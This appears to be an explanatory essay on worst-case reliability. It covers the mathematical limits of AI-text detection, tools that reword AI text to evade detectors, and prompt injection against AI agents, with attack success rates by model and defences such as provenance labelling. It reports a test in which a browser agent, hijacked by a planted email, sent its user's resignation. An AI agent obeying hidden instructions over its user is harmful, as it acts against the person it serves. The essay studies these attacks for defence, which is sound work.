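Suppose that a filter sorts 99.9% of ordinary emails correctly, so it gets about 1,000 wrong in a million. If a scammer finds one message that slips through and sends it to a million people, the filter gets all of those wrong too, although its score on ordinary emails is still 99.9%. That score is the filter's *average-case* reliability. Its *worst-case* reliability, meaning its success rate on the inputs an opponent would choose, is zero. (The rare hard cases of an NP-hard problem seldom trouble anyone in practice, but an opponent would look for exactly those.)

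Testers can estimate average-case reliability by drawing ordinary inputs at random, but they can't randomly sample the attacks that people will think of later. If every attack they try fails, they have learned only that those attacks fail.

### The ceiling on detecting AI text

The mathematics is clearest for deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper limit on how well any detector can do this.

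A detector gives each text a score and flags those that score above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more AI texts but also flags more human ones. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) sums up this trade-off over every possible cutoff. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 1/2 for one that guesses.

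The ceiling depends on how much AI writing differs from human writing. For any collection of possible texts, the share of AI writing that falls into it may differ from the share of human writing that does. The *total variation distance*, or TV, is the largest such difference. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

The texts that a detector flags are one such collection. The share of AI texts it catches therefore cannot exceed the share of human texts it flags by more than TV. If x is the share of human texts flagged, the detector catches at most x + TV of the AI texts, and never more than all of them. The area under that line is

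AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595. The same reasoning limits the share of AI texts a detector can catch while flagging at most 1% of human texts.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts caught when flagging 1% of human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that a plagiarism detector should catch over 90% of AI texts and flag under 1% of human ones. No detector can quite meet this standard even when the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human writing is 0.89, which means that the two barely overlap.

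The proof holds for any detector and any two kinds of writing. The researchers' prediction that detection will get harder also assumes that better language models write more like people. Nobody can measure TV directly for real text, because there are too many possible texts. The researchers' evidence came from small networks trained on artificial three-token sequences, and from four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, after they had reduced its vocabulary to five groups of tokens. TV shrank as the models grew in both cases, but this is weak evidence about today's models.

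A better reason to expect total variation distance (TV) to shrink is that someone who wants to escape detection could train a model to imitate a particular group of writers. If the imitation were perfect, TV would be 0 and the text would contain no information about who wrote it, so no detector could do better than guessing.

### More text from the same writer

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to judge. They showed that if all the texts come from the same source and TV for a single text is above zero, TV for the whole set approaches 1 as the set grows. By their formula, the number of texts needed is proportional to 1/TV², so a detector needs four times as many texts when the TV for a single text is halved.

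Suppose, for example, that 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human sentences have some feature, and the two kinds of writing differ in no other way. TV for one sentence is then 0.1. A detector that counted the feature would have an AUROC of about 0.92 with 100 sentences and about 0.99 with 300. But if its threshold were set to flag only 1% of human writers, it would catch a little over a third of AI writers from 100 sentences and nearly 90% from 300.

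Chakraborty and colleagues found the same effect in practice. With text from older models, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

Their theorem and the one by Sadasivan and colleagues are compatible. Which matters more depends on how much text there is. A social media account, the example Chakraborty and colleagues give, may have thousands of posts. A teacher with a single essay cannot ask for 300 more by the same writer, and if the student wrote half of it, the text no longer comes from one source. An opponent can also make AI text so similar to human text that the detector needs more text than exists. For example, if the feature appeared in 50.5% of AI sentences and 49.5% of human ones, an AUROC of 0.99 would take about 30,000 sentences, or roughly five novels.

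### How detectors do in 2026

On text that nobody has disguised, detectors are now very good. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested them on 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that received only a written instruction and the text, each caught 97% of the texts that AI had written entirely. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Carbon flagged one and Pangram none. (One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.)

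These results also put a minimum on TV, since TV is at least the share of AI texts a detector catches minus the share of human texts it flags. For the texts in this test, TV must be about 0.97 or more. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, but their ordinary writing has not become hard to tell from a person's, and the improvement has helped detection. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o correctly judged who had written the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time.

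Detectors do worse on human writing that AI has reworded, and on text from models they were not trained on. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT existed. An earlier version of the detector Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta.

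The researchers' own detectors show that the failure on Muse-Glimmer was a temporary limit. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector trained on rewrites by Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while one trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97.4% of them. But the problem can return with any new model, and running all 23 specialised detectors together wrongly flagged about one in eight human-written abstracts.

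None of those models was set up to escape detection. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) added an opponent, a commercial tool designed to defeat detectors. Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, flagged none of the 306 original abstracts from 2013–15. Pangram caught over 80% of the versions that a Gemini model had rewritten, and GPTZero caught roughly 60%. After the tool had reworked the AI versions, the detectors flagged at most 4% of them, a failure that a test without the tool would have missed.

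Karr and colleagues did not check whether the reworked abstracts kept their meaning. Newer detectors may recognise the tool's output, but its makers can then change the tool. The theorem shows that detectors would fail if the tool's output became identical to human writing, but it does not show whether that will ever happen.

More information would help, as it does with other permanent limits. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation of the work. A developer can also make TV large by adding a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that all the major developers would have to add watermarks, since otherwise people could use a model without one.

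### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An opponent may want to take control of an AI agent. One way is *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material the AI reads, such as an email or a web page, so that it follows them instead of its user's. In OpenAI's test of its own browser agent, a user asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

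On December 8, 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. He compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that makes a database treat data as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data. But a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. He therefore saw "a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

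Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Neither expectation comes with a proof. David C's reason concerns how present language models take in text, so it might not apply to a model built differently. OpenAI's comparison with scams points to a difficulty that would remain whatever the model's design. If a user tells an agent to deal with whatever her manager asks for, the manager's email is both data and instructions. The agent has to judge whether the email is genuine and whether the user would want it obeyed, and people get such judgements wrong too. This is a good reason to expect that some attacks will always succeed, but it does not establish a minimum number.

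### Attack success rates

Attack success rates have fallen a long way. Much of the public evidence comes from tests by the security firm Gray Swan, which measure how often an attack succeeds on one attempt and within several. The table also shows how often repeated attempts would succeed if each had the same independent chance of success. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and describe a separate test of a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The rest come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

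| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | 38%, 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (graphical interface) | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The success rate for one attempt greatly understates what a persistent attacker can do. The measured rates for repeated attempts are still lower than they would be if attempts were independent, probably because some situations resist almost every attack while others fail after a few attempts, much as agents always succeed at some tasks and always fail at others. An attacker who can choose the situation will look for the vulnerable ones.

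Scale matters too. At 0.2%, an attacker who reached a million agents once each would take over about 2,000 of them.

Other companies' models did worse on the Gray Swan test that Schneier reports from July 2026. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests that August, attacks hidden in material that GPT-5.6 models read succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives an October figure that implies a rate of about 2.9% for GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI's newer model was hardly better on this measure. TechRepublic notes that such percentages are the share of test attempts that succeeded, not the chance of a real breach.

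Two broader tests found no model that was immune or nearly immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against each model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that includes much older models, judged an average of 19.6% of attacked runs to be compromised.

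The best single result against prompt injection is Opus 5's 0% failure rate across 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's pessimism. Even if those scenarios had been a random sample of future attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Future attackers will also have had time to study the model.

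Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test of small models trained to resist attacks, in which persistent attackers succeeded more often. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers who kept adapting for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of a set of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks as known weak spots, so the gap overstates the effect of persistence, though attackers also choose weak spots.

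### Could a different design remove the weakness?

Developers can limit what a fooled model is able to do, instead of trying to make the model impossible to fool. David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model's judgement. One rule he likes is that a model processing information from someone should have no more power than that person. An agent reading a stranger's email could not then open the user's files or send messages in the user's name, whatever instructions the email contained.

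A more flexible version tracks where information came from. Ordinary software labels each document as trusted or untrusted, passes the label on to anything the model produces after reading it, and checks the labels before each action. A rule might forbid any payment that depends on untrusted text. Microsoft's FIDES works roughly this way, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as preventing such attacks deterministically, meaning that fixed rules block them rather than just make them less likely.

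This can give a real guarantee, because the persuasiveness of the hidden text has no effect on the program that checks the labels. The guarantee covers only the actions that the rules forbid, and it holds only if the rules and the labelling software are correct. A dishonest web page could still put a falsehood into the agent's summary, because a summary has to depend on what the page contains.

The protection also makes the agent less useful. In the test that Help Net Security reports, a tool called PromptGuard, which discards any document it flags as suspicious, blocked slightly more attacks of one kind than the specially trained model did. But the agent using PromptGuard finished only 16% of its users' tasks, because the discarded documents often contained information the agent needed.

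Rules based on labels cause a similar problem when the user wants the agent to act on a stranger's message. An agent that is barred from making payments in response to outside emails cannot pay an invoice that arrives by email. The developer could let it pay small sums to known suppliers, or have it ask the user to approve each payment, though a convincing enough false invoice might then fool the user.
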